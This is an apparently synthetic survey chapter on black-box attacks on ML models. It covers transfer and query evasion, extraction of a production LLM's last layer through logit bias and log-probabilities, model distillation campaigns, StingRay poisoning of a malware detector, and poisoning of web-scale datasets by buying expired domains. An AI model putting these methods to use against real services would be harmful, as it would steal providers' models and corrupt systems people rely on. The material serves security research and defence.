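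Without queries, an attacker can't tell when to stop refining an image. Suya, Suri and colleagues ran transfer attacks for longer than usual and tested the altered images on the target after every iteration. The images fooled the surrogates almost at once, but success against the target often kept rising long afterwards. The success rate of one attack that aimed for a chosen class rose from below 20 per cent to nearly 80. Against a target with adversarial training, though, success peaked after about ten iterations, while the attack still appeared to be improving on the surrogates. The researchers could see this peak because they had access to the target.

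### Comparing attackers with the same access

By 2023 there were so many query and transfer attacks, with such different assumptions, that it was hard to say which were better. Suya, Suri and colleagues collected 164 of them and sorted them by what the attacker has, along four dimensions:

- Interactive queries: whether the attacker can query the target before sending the final image.
- Feedback: whether the interface returns only a label, scores for the top few classes or scores for all of them.
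- Quality of auxiliary data: whether the attacker's own data has no overlap, partial overlap or complete overlap with the kind of data the target learned from.
- Quantity of auxiliary data: whether there is enough of it to train a useful model.

They treat a surrogate model that someone else has published as a separate advantage, and grade it by the data it was trained on. An attacker who downloads one may hold no data and still benefit from what the model learned from its training data.

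The four dimensions give a grid of 24 cells, and Suya, Suri and colleagues found no attacks for 12 of them. The empty cells include some likely situations. Anyone can collect many images from the internet that only partly resemble a target's training data, but no attack in the survey assumed an attacker with such images. Many commercial services return scores for the top few classes, and only the attack by Ilyas and colleagues was designed for that.

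To see whether the gap was easy to fill, Suya, Suri and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to an interface that shows only the top label and its score. With up to 100,000 queries, the adapted attack did much better than the one by Ilyas and colleagues, but a label-only attack mostly beat it. Access to the score can't make the best possible attack worse, so the result shows that researchers had not yet learned to use it. Published query counts are therefore upper limits on the number of queries an attacker needs, and a comparison of two interfaces partly reflects how much work has gone into attacking each one.

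The same survey found that unequal access can make a new attack look better than it is. Tashiro and colleagues had proposed ODS-RGF, which uses surrogate models to choose promising query directions. It needed fewer queries than the Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya, Suri and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could. They used the surrogates to design an altered image, tried it on the target, and ran the Square Attack only if that image failed.

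| Attack | Uses the surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Surrogates first, then Square Attack | Yes | 100% | 117 |

The older attack now needed less than a tenth of the new one's queries. The very low average query count suggests that most images transferred immediately and never needed the Square Attack. The experiment overturns only one claim, and Suya, Suri and colleagues call it preliminary, but they argue that the same reversal can happen whenever a paper compares a well-equipped attacker with a poorly equipped one. The surrogates reduced the number of queries by a factor of about 20 while the interface stayed the same.

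### Fewer queries, and limits on them

Recent work has continued to use outside models to save queries. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, start from the geometry of a classifier. For a small change to an image, they treat the scores as straight-line functions of the inputs. Let m be the gap between the scores of the correct class and its closest rival, and let w be the difference between the two classes' slopes. The smallest change that closes the gap is then

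δ = (m / ‖w‖²) · w

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. (For the refused loan applicant, m is 1 and w is the pair 2 and −1, which gives the changes of 0.4 and −0.2.) This δ is a combination of the slopes for two classes, and any gradient that an attack follows is likewise a combination of the slopes for all the classes. With 1,000 classes and 150,528 inputs, the useful directions at any one image therefore fill at most 1,000 dimensions. A search that picks directions at random from all 150,528 wastes most of its queries.

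The attacker can't see those slopes, so Liu, Shi and colleagues estimate the useful directions from a different model. They compute gradients on a reference model, train a second network to compress them into fewer dimensions, and draw the attack's random patterns from that smaller space. They report substantial and consistent improvements for both score-based and label-based attacks, even when the reference model and the data differ a lot from the target's. Their attacker can query the target and holds data unlike the target's own. This combination is close to some of the cells Suya, Suri and colleagues had found empty.

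Fewer queries make an attack cheaper and harder to notice. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright point out that a provider could treat a burst of very similar queries as fraud, and Liu, Shi and colleagues warn that high query counts can alert the provider. Papernot and colleagues doubted that detection would stop an attacker, who could spread the queries over many accounts, but they expected that training a surrogate would take more queries for more complex models with larger inputs.

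Some attackers face no limit on queries. Suya, Suri and colleagues give the example of a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside a secure enclave, a part of the processor that keeps the parameters encrypted. The attacker can query the model as often as the hardware allows but can't read the parameters.

### What "black-box" leaves out

The term "black-box" covers attackers with different levels of access. Papernot and colleagues use it for an attacker who sees only labels, and Ilyas and colleagues for one who sees the probability of every class. Suya, Suri and colleagues also include an attacker who can't query the target. Chen, Zhang and colleagues noted in 2017 that the term's meaning changed with the attacker's capability.

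The term "black-box" also doesn't specify what the attacker already knows. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, observe that much of the black-box literature assumes the attacker knows the target's architecture and uses it to build shadow models. They describe access to the model separately from possession of similar data, so a black-box attacker may have part of the real training set. In the survey by Suya, Suri and colleagues, many attacks that use no queries rely on data from the same distribution as the target's training data, or on a published surrogate model trained on such data. Such an attacker may do better than one who can send thousands of queries but sees only labels and has no data.

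Training a surrogate model does not necessarily reveal the target's parameters. Papernot and colleagues used digits drawn on a trackpad to train a surrogate that was 67 per cent accurate, while its target, MetaMind's model, was 95 per cent accurate. They knew all the surrogate's parameters but none of the target's, and their attack worked because the two models made similar mistakes. Recovering the target's parameters would take a different kind of query attack. Liu, Li and colleagues exclude model stealing from their study on the grounds that it essentially turns a black-box model into a white-box one, which is too strong a claim for surrogates like this one.

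## Learning a hidden language model's parameters from its API

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered actual parameters from language models that OpenAI offered only through an API, the interface other programs use to send requests to a model and receive its answers. They assumed no knowledge of the parameters and could only send queries. They extracted the entire last layer of two models for less than $20.

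### Why the scores reveal the width

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Most of its layers turn the prompt p into a list of h numbers called the hidden state, and h is the model's width. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W, which has one row for each token, to give every token a score:

scores = W · g(p)

where g stands for all the earlier layers. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. The open LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

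Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four colours and a width of two. Three prompts produce the hidden states (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0), which the attacker can't see.

| Token | Row of W (hidden) | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| green | 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| blue | 0, 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| black | 3, 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The third list of scores is twice the second minus the first. Any further prompt will also give a combination of the first two lists, because its hidden state has only two numbers and is therefore a combination of the first two hidden states. If the attacker makes the lists the columns of a matrix, the matrix's rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a combination of the others. Here the rank is two, which is the width. With a real model, the attacker sends random prompts until new responses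 stop raising the rank. The method would underestimate the width if the hidden states or the rows of W filled fewer than h dimensions, which Carlini and colleagues consider very unlikely.

Computers round their results, so no real response is an exact combination of earlier ones. The attacker therefore uses singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into perpendicular directions and gives each a size. Directions that come from the model have large sizes, while those that come from rounding have tiny ones, so the attacker counts the directions before the steepest drop in size to estimate the model's width. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models whose widths they knew, and the count was within one of the true width for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, and found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

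### Recovering the last layer

The attacker on the four-colour model can also use the first two lists of scores as an estimate of W. The estimated rows are (1, 2) for red, (3, 3) for green, (4, 2) for blue and (5, 7) for black. They equal the true rows multiplied by a matrix G with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), whose columns are the first two hidden states. The attacker doesn't know G. A model with the estimated rows as its last layer and the hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 2) would produce the same scores for all three prompts.

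Carlini and colleagues prove that an attacker can never recover W exactly from the scores of a transformer with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The loan applicant who saw only approvals and refusals couldn't find the exact weights either. Carlini and colleagues' attack recovers W · G, where G contains h² unknown numbers. In theory an attacker could cut the unknowns to about half that, but the researchers have no efficient way to do it.

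An attacker can use even an inexact W to work out scores they haven't observed. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, who discovered the same weakness independently, show this in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). Suppose a new prompt to the four-colour model gives red a score of 5 and green a score of 9. Only the first list plus twice the second fits both numbers, so blue must score 8 and black 19. For a model with 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this method reduces the API calls needed for a full set of scores from 25,000 to about 800, once the attacker has collected enough full sets to start with.

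### Getting scores out of a restricted API

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned every token's score. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. Its logit bias setting also let users add a number between −100 and 100 to the scores of up to 300 tokens, for example to steer the model towards certain words. An attacker could recover all the scores by using these two features together.

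A token's log-probability is its score minus a constant that is the same for every token in that response. The constant disappears when the attacker subtracts one log-probability from another. Let R be the most likely token, i a token that the attacker boosts by B, z their original scores and y the log-probabilities that the API returns. Then

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Suppose the API for the four-colour model shows only the top two tokens. On the first prompt, the attacker boosts red by 10. Its score rises from 1 to 11, and the API shows red 6 above black. Without the boost, red is 4 below black. Doing the same for green and blue gives scores relative to black of −4, −2, −1 and 0 for red, green, blue and black. The attacker doesn't learn the absolute scores, but the third list of differences is still twice the second minus the first.

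An API that shows five tokens reveals four differences per query, because one of the five has to be R. The attacker doesn't need the whole vocabulary to find the width, since scores for slightly more than h tokens are enough. Finding the width is therefore much cheaper than extracting the layer. Carlini and colleagues attacked five OpenAI models in use on 1 January 2024:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
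|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the attacks and confirmed that all five widths were correct. To keep the weights secure, the researchers did not extract the last layer of the three models with estimated costs. For the other two, they compared the result with the real W after choosing the best G. The typical error was below 0.001, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialised model in their tests on open models.

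OpenAI also asked them not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models. Leaving gpt-3.5-turbo's width out of one paper did little to protect it, because anyone with an account could measure it. Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of about 4,096 in the same month, from queries costing less than $1,000.

### How the providers responded

Carlini and colleagues describe the disclosure in a blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They thought of the attack in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on production APIs. They notified the vulnerable providers that December. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited queries that combine logit bias with log-probabilities. Providers that had never offered logit bias, such as Anthropic, were not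 vulnerable to this attack.

The attack still works under this restriction, but it takes more queries. An attacker who has logit bias but sees only the chosen token can raise another token's score until that token becomes the output. On the four-colour model's first prompt, red overtakes black when the boost passes 4, the difference between their scores. The attacker can find that point by repeated halving, as the loan applicant did. The best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query when the API showed five log-probabilities.

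An API would still leak other tokens' probabilities if it showed only the top token's log-probability and let users do nothing except lower a token's score by one. Lowering blue's score on the first prompt raises black's probability from 66 to 78 per cent, because the probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. An attacker can calculate how likely blue was from the size of the rise. Carlini and colleagues show that one such query per token is enough in principle, though rounding makes the results less precise.

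A provider could remove logit bias or replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, though legitimate users would lose some functionality. It could also add noise to the scores, which might make the model less useful. Or it could mislead the attacker by adding false dimensions to the last layer and filling them with small random numbers. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide this way. Finlayson and colleagues found no obvious fix that preserved both the architecture and the API's usefulness. They would rather providers kept the leak, because customers can use it to check which model they are paying for and whether the provider has changed it without notice.

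Log-probabilities reveal information about a model even without logit bias. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues inferred a model's number format from a single API call. They look for a constant that can be added to all 20 log-probabilities to give numbers that a particular format can represent. By this test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit scores, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. Log-probabilities also shift when a model is changed, and in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin describes how to monitor for such changes by requesting one token at a time.

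### What stayed hidden

The attack on OpenAI's models recovers only the last layer. It depends on that layer being linear, and everything before it includes non-linear steps. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. They also see no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered, except that a model's width often indicates its total size. A later section covers what an attacker can do with a complete set of weights.

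Earlier attacks had recovered small networks almost completely, but they relied on feeding in continuously varying inputs and reading very precise outputs. Language models don't meet these conditions, since they accept only whole tokens. Carlini and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues in which an attacker with a different capability, running programs on the same server as a language model, could recover the sizes of all its hidden layers.

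### Explanations as a source of parameters

Besides developer conveniences such as logit bias, some services offer explanations of their decisions, which can reveal much more than a label or a score. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. It treats what the attacker knows about the model and what the interface discloses as separate dimensions. A service can hide every parameter and still return the gradient of its output with respect to the input. Calling the attacker black-box then understates how much the answers reveal, while white-box wrongly implies access to the parameters.

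The lender's model shows how large the difference can be. The applicant who saw scores needed three queries to work out 2a − b − 1. If the website also returned the gradient, her first query would give her 2 and −1 directly, and the score would give her the constant. Suppose instead that the site shows only "approved" or "refused" but gives refused applicants a counterfactual explanation, which is the smallest change that would get them approved. An applicant with a = 1 and b = 2 would learn that a = 1.4 and b = 1.8 is enough. That point lies on the boundary, and the shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at right angles, so this one answer reveals the entire approval rule, though not the exact weights.

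Larger models can't be recovered from one query, but gradients still reduce the number of queries needed. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study in which Milli and colleagues trained copies of a network that classified MNIST digits. A copy needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries when the target returned only labels. Each gradient contains 784 numbers, one for each pixel in an MNIST image, while each label is one of ten digits. Limiting queries therefore protects a model much less if each answer contains a gradient.

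Milli and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, exactly recovering a two-layer network with h hidden units and d inputs takes a number of gradient queries proportional to h log h. With labels instead of gradients, the number of queries grows at least as fast as d times h. It depends on d because each label carries so little information, whereas a gradient covers all the inputs at once.

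The benefit of explanations to an attacker varies a lot between settings, and many of the studies changed other parts of the attack when they added explanations. Oksuz and colleagues argue that studies should compare the same attacker with and without the explanation. Yan and colleagues came close to this comparison, and found that explanations improved a copy's accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and by 9.25 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In another study, explanations of individual pixels did not help an attacker copy image classifiers.

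Turning off explanations may not be enough, because an attacker can build a surrogate model and generate explanations from it. Another study by Yan and colleagues found that this kept part of the advantage. An attacker might also obtain an explanation that the service produced for someone else, for example from a shared or stolen report. Oksuz and colleagues point out that limiting queries does little to prevent this.

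### Copying behaviour instead of parameters

Milli and colleagues copied the digit classifier, and Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layer. Both are forms of model extraction, but they produce different results. Carlini and colleagues distinguish two goals, neither of which requires the target's actual parameters. An attacker who wants accuracy needs a copy that does as well as the target on some task, while one who wants fidelity needs a copy that gives the same answer as the target on every input.

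For a company that wants a competitive language model, a copy that is good at the right tasks is usually enough. The standard method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It requires only the text of the answers, not scores, logit bias or explanations. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude models without permission. Anthropic says the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, of which MiniMax generated over 13 million. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and says the companies used resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace each one it bans. It says it identified the companies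 from internet addresses, technical details of requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

TechInformed reported that none of the three had responded publicly, or to media requests, by the time it published its article on the February accusations. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) made further accusations against seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them:

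| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These numbers come mostly from Anthropic's own records, so outsiders can't easily check them. Anthropic also has an interest in how people read them, because it competes with the companies it accuses. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently supported export restrictions to slow China's progress in AI, and Anthropic presents the campaigns as an argument for those restrictions.

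Others have made similar accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded its access restrictions to collect outputs, and Google documented similar attempts against its Gemini models. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the FBI and two other US agencies issued an alert in September naming six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and MiniMax. These accounts make it more likely that large-scale distillation took place, but they don't confirm Anthropic's totals.

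The totals also don't measure how much the companies gained. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and that several companies used Claude to grade answers or help with their own research. It reports that its own experiments produced significant improvements from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but gives no figures. It also warns that a distilled model doesn't inherit the safeguards that stop people from misusing Claude.

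Google and OpenAI could make Carlini and colleagues' attack more expensive by restricting a setting that few customers needed. Distillation is harder to restrict because it uses the answers that customers pay for. Anthropic says it now shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text to make transcripts less useful for training. Its other measures mostly limit who can send queries. It looks for networks of linked accounts, blocks requests that it attributes to distillation and asks some users to verify their identity. But a company can train on Claude's answers without querying it. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

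## An experiment that limits knowledge and control separately

Gmail's file classifier, the commercial image services and OpenAI's language models differ in too many ways for success rates against them to show how much knowledge matters compared with capability. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) compared the two more directly in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*. They began with an attacker who knew a classifier completely and could change any part of its input, then removed some of the attacker's knowledge or control and measured how often the same attack still worked.

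### Readable and writable features

Suciu and colleagues call their framework FAIL, after its four dimensions: features, algorithm, instances and leverage. For an input x made up of features x₁ to xₙ, they describe the attacker as follows:

- Feature knowledge, R = {xᵢ ∈ x : xᵢ is readable}: the features the attacker knows.
- Algorithm knowledge, A′: the learning algorithm the attacker uses to build a surrogate, which may differ from the target's.
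- Instance knowledge, S′: the labelled training records the attacker holds, which may include all, some or none of the target's.
- Leverage, W = {xᵢ ∈ x : xᵢ is writable}: the features the attacker can change.

Features, algorithm and instances are kinds of knowledge, while leverage is a capability. For the loan applicant whose debt is on public record, R contains both income and debt but W contains only income. For the applicant who can alter neither figure, R stays the same and W is empty. A feature can also be writable without being readable. For example, a malware detector may use a secret reputation score that a malware author can't see but may be able to influence.

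W is less detailed than Biggio and Roli's Φ because it lists which features an attacker can change but not by how much. Suciu and colleagues put limits on the size of changes in a separate list of constraints, along with limits on the number of queries and poisoned records. FAIL therefore has no dimension for query access, and none of the attackers in the experiments queries the target.

The framework helped reveal assumptions that earlier papers hadn't stated. For example, Papernot and colleagues specified what their attacker knew about the algorithm and the data, but not that the attacker could see and change every pixel.

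### Evasion on handwritten digits

The first experiment used JSMA, an earlier evasion attack that changes pairs of pixels to raise the score of the label the attacker wants or lower the scores of the others. The target, a small neural network trained on 50,000 MNIST digits, was almost 99 per cent accurate. Suciu and colleagues ran 100 attacks in each of 11 settings. The attacker had to train a surrogate in every setting except the white-box and leverage ones.

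| What limits the attacker | Success on the attacker's own model | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box) | 80% | 80% |
| Features: 32% of pixels unknown | 67% | 3% |
| Features: 62% of pixels unknown | 86% | 7% |
| Algorithm: surrogate has one hidden layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| Algorithm: surrogate has narrower layers | 82% | 20% |
| Instances: 35,000 of the target's images | 93% | 18% |
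| Instances: 45,000 images, some not the target's | 90% | 18% |
| Instances: 50,000 images, some not the target's | 96% | 19% |
| Leverage: 18% of pixels changeable | 80% | 4% |
| Leverage: 41% of pixels changeable | 80% | 34% |
| Leverage: 62% of pixels changeable | 80% | 80% |

The published percentages of unknown pixels are probably the percentages that the attacker could still see. An MNIST image is 28 pixels square, and Suciu and colleagues hid a frame either three or six pixels wide. A three-pixel frame leaves 22 by 22 pixels visible, or 62 per cent of the image, and a six-pixel frame leaves 33 per cent, which matches the published figures. If so, the attacker who saw less of the image also did worse, succeeding 3 per cent of the time instead of 7.

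Two of these attackers could alter the same part of the image, the inner 22 by 22 pixels, but knowledge made a large difference to their success. The one who knew the whole model succeeded 80 per cent of the time, while the one who had trained a surrogate on images without the frame succeeded at most 7 per cent of the time.

Much of that difference probably came from losing the exact parameters. The attacker with 50,000 images used the target's architecture and had 80 per cent of its training set, but succeeded only 19 per cent of the time. Having fewer images hardly changed the result. Hiding the frame reduced success further, but the outer pixels of an MNIST image are mostly blank, so it is unclear how much useful information the attacker lost.

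The leverage results may underestimate the attacker. Suciu and colleagues simulated limited leverage by discarding changes near the edge of the image. The attacker's own success rate stayed at 80 per cent in all three settings, which suggests that the attacker designed each image as if every pixel could change. An attacker who knew about the restriction could have put all the changes in the middle, and might have done better than 4 or 34 per cent.

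### Perceived and actual success

Suciu and colleagues call the attacker's success rate on the surrogate model the perceived rate. For every attacker with a surrogate, this rate was much higher than the success rate on the target. The attacker keeps changing an image until it fools the surrogate, so some of the changes exploit mistakes that only the surrogate makes. The surrogate with one hidden layer fewer was the easiest to fool, at 99 per cent, but only 10 per cent of the attacks designed on it worked on the target. An attacker who can't query the target can't see this gap before launching the attack.

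These results seem to conflict with the much higher success rates that Papernot and colleagues reported, and with their claim that the surrogate's architecture matters little. Suciu and colleagues suggest that the earlier surrogates were closer to their targets because the attacker built the training set with a method that requires queries. JSMA also has a harder goal, because it must produce a particular wrong label.

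### StingRay, a poisoning attack

Suciu and colleagues then limited the same four dimensions for an attacker who poisons the training data. Their attack, StingRay, makes a classifier give a chosen wrong label to one target input without changing that input. Suppose someone has written a malicious Android app and wants a malware detector to pass it. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a harmless app that resembles the malicious one.
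2. Copy a few of the malicious app's features into it, such as a request for permission to change the user's contacts.
3. Estimate how much damage the new app would do to the detector's other decisions, and discard it if the damage is too obvious.
4. Add the app to the surrogate's training set, retrain the surrogate, and repeat until it passes the malicious app or the attacker reaches a set limit.

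Each altered app trains the detector to associate a few more of the malicious app's features with harmless software. The attacker doesn't control the labels, so the altered apps must still look harmless to whoever labels them. To check whether they did, Suciu and colleagues built thousands of such apps and submitted them to VirusTotal. Of the 11,847 that weren't based on apps VirusTotal already flagged, 89 per cent were labelled harmless.

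Suciu and colleagues tested StingRay on Drebin, a linear malware detector with 545,333 features, and on a neural network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 78 per cent accuracy. For photographs, the attack measures similarity in the network's third hidden layer instead of in the pixels. They used 100 target photographs and ran 1,717 attacks on Drebin. They left out the third step to isolate the effect of the four dimensions. The table gives actual success, which counts an attack only if it worked on the surrogate and then on the target.

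| What limits the attacker | Photographs | Android malware |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box) | 70% | 50% |
| Features | 63–71% | 3–12% |
| Algorithm | 65–67% | 33–35% |
| Instances: only part of the training set | 68% | 27% |
| Instances: data not all from the training set | 62–69% | 21–29% |
| Leverage | 70–78% | 32% |

None of the limits made much difference to attacks on photographs. Success was highest, at 78 per cent, when the attacker could change only three quarters of the image, compared with 70 per cent for the white-box attacker. Suciu and colleagues think that smaller changes made the poisoned images less conspicuous, but with 100 targets a difference of eight points could be chance. Even the white-box attacker achieved less than the 78 per cent success it perceived, because the training software processed images in a slightly different order each time. Complete knowledge of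 the current model doesn't let a poisoning attacker predict with certainty the result of training that hasn't happened yet.

These results don't establish that poisoning depends less on knowledge than evasion does. The photograph classifier made far more mistakes than the digit classifier to begin with, and the attacker always aimed for its second most likely label. The attacker could also control how many poisoned images went into each training batch, a capability that leverage doesn't measure. The neural network learned from batches of 32 images, and Suciu and colleagues tried filling 4, 16 or all 32 places with poisoned images and kept whichever number worked best. Many real attackers could add images to a training set without being able to arrange the batches.

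Feature knowledge mattered most on Drebin. With a surrogate that used 20 per cent of the features, the attacker perceived a 79 per cent success rate but achieved 3 per cent. With 60 per cent, the achieved rate rose only to 12 per cent. A surrogate can also make an attacker too pessimistic. In one algorithm setting, 48 per cent of the attacks would have succeeded if the attacker had launched them all, but only 35 per cent did because the attacker launched only those that had worked on the surrogate.

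Suciu and colleagues conclude that keeping features secret is the most promising defence for a linear classifier. However, their attacker used one surrogate and didn't try to discover the missing features. Against Gmail's file classifier, an attacker using thousands of surrogates overcame a similar defence.

A test on Drebin also varies knowledge and capability together. In the limited-leverage settings, the attacker could change only features taken from the manifest, the file that lists an app's permissions and components. These features make up about 40 per cent of the total.

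| Training apps the attacker has | All features changeable | Only manifest features changeable |
|---|---|---|
| All 85,148 | 50% | 32% |
| 8,514 | 27% | 16% |

Limited leverage reduced success by 36 per cent for the attacker with all the data and by 41 per cent for the one with a tenth of it. More knowledge helped both attackers but didn't make up for being unable to change some features.

### Full knowledge with little leverage

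Suciu and colleagues also attacked a system that predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit. It uses 72 features from vulnerability databases and Twitter posts. The attacker has written an exploit for one vulnerability and doesn't want the system to warn potential victims. They can post about other vulnerabilities, using words that usually appear in posts about that one, so that the system associates those words with vulnerabilities nobody exploits.

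This attacker can only change the Twitter features of existing training records. The list of vulnerabilities comes from the databases, so the attacker can't add records or change the features that come from there. In 1,932 simulated attacks, each altering up to 20 records, the attacker knew the system completely but succeeded only 6 per cent of the time. Suciu and colleagues attribute this to the features outside the attacker's control. If the data contained few vulnerabilities similar to the attacker's, the attack would have needed to alter more than 20 records.

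Their fourth system predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach, partly from blacklists of suspicious internet addresses. They again gave the attacker full knowledge. The attack succeeded 5 per cent of the time when the attacker could influence only some of the blacklist features and 63 per cent when it could influence more. The two scenarios also differ in other ways, since one involves tampering with a blacklist and the other breaking into organisations, but the size of the gap suggests that control over the features mattered a great deal.

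### Varying several kinds of knowledge together

Apart from the tests on Drebin's manifest, Suciu and colleagues mostly limited one dimension at a time, using a single attack on each small model. Real attackers usually lack several kinds of knowledge at once. Most of the eight cases in the DUMB framework by Alecci and colleagues combine these gaps in knowledge, but the framework doesn't vary leverage, so in every case the attacker can change any pixel.

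Alecci and colleagues trained 72 models and found that a difference in architecture between the surrogate and the target weakened surrogate-based attacks the most. Many of these attacks almost always failed when the architectures differed. Simple edits that need no surrogate, such as blurring an image or covering part of it with a black square, beat the surrogate-based attacks in 79 to 101 of 336 comparisons, depending on the task, and most often when the architectures differed. The black square was the most effective edit, but also the most visible.

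Some differences in success depended more on the target than on the attacker's knowledge. Attacks transferred more easily when the classifier was less accurate, so the digit and photograph results of Suciu and colleagues should be compared with caution. A classifier trained on 20 per cent men and 80 per cent women was easily made to misclassify pictures of men, whatever balance the attacker had used for the surrogate. Alecci and colleagues warn that spam and malware filters could have a similar weakness, because their training data is often unbalanced. The tasks in Alecci and colleagues' experiment were much simpler, with only two classes each.

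*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), by Demontis and colleagues, had already identified the target's vulnerability as one of two main factors in transfer, for both evasion and poisoning. The other was the surrogate's complexity, and simpler surrogates worked better. Alecci and colleagues say their results don't fit this finding, but they measure complexity by the number of parameters, and the surrogate they call most effective has the fewest parameters.

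*DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) extended the framework to targets with adversarial training. It tested 240 models, including some trained with nine versions of that defence, in about 130,000 evaluations. The attacker's surrogates had no adversarial training, so the attacker might also be wrong about whether the target had a defence.

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied four of the eight cases to detectors of faked faces. Their strongest attack succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time when the attacker had the target model, and 89.8 per cent when the surrogate had a different architecture. Suciu and colleagues and Alecci and colleagues found far larger drops, so how much it helps to know the architecture seems to depend heavily on the task and the attack. Success fell to about 65 per cent when the attacked images came from a different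 dataset. Serrano and colleagues trained every detector on the same dataset, so this result doesn't show how much success falls when the surrogate is trained on different data.

Knowledge of the target's defences can also affect how well attacks transfer. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), attacks on undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers reduced accuracy by an average of 49 percentage points more with an undefended surrogate than with the best defended one. On ImageNet, the difference was 25 points. Defended surrogates generally worked better against defended targets, though some attacks were exceptions. An attacker who learns only whether a target has a defence can therefore choose a better surrogate.

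## Planting text in training data and in documents a model reads

Suciu and colleagues assumed that their poisoning attackers could put altered records into a training set, and most research on poisoning assumes the same. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied how an outsider could do this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Developers train large models on text and images from millions of websites, far more than anyone could check by hand. Carlini and colleagues found two ways to change the data developers collect. Both require knowing how or when the data is collected, but nothing about the model.

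### Buying part of a dataset

LAION-400M is a list of about 400 million web addresses of images, each with a caption. The maintainers of such lists usually don't distribute the images themselves, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so anyone training on the images has to download each one from its original site, perhaps years later. By then some site owners have let their domain names expire. Whoever buys an expired domain name controls what its addresses return, and can give later users of the list a different image from the one the maintainers saw.

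Carlini and colleagues checked ten such datasets for expired domains that were for sale. For about $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M (roughly 41,000) or in a similar list called COYO-700M (roughly 75,000). For $1,000, the share rose to at least 0.05 per cent of LAION-400M or 0.1 per cent of COYO-700M. COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in the meantime.

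The attack only affects people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. To see whether anyone was still downloading them, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset, returned an error message for every image and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The researchers tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M. After they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025 per cent of the total), a model trained on the dataset gave a chosen picture their intended wrong label 60 per cent of the time. In a second test, also with 1,000 images, they made an image generator's safety filter classify a chosen picture as explicit more than 90 per cent of the time.

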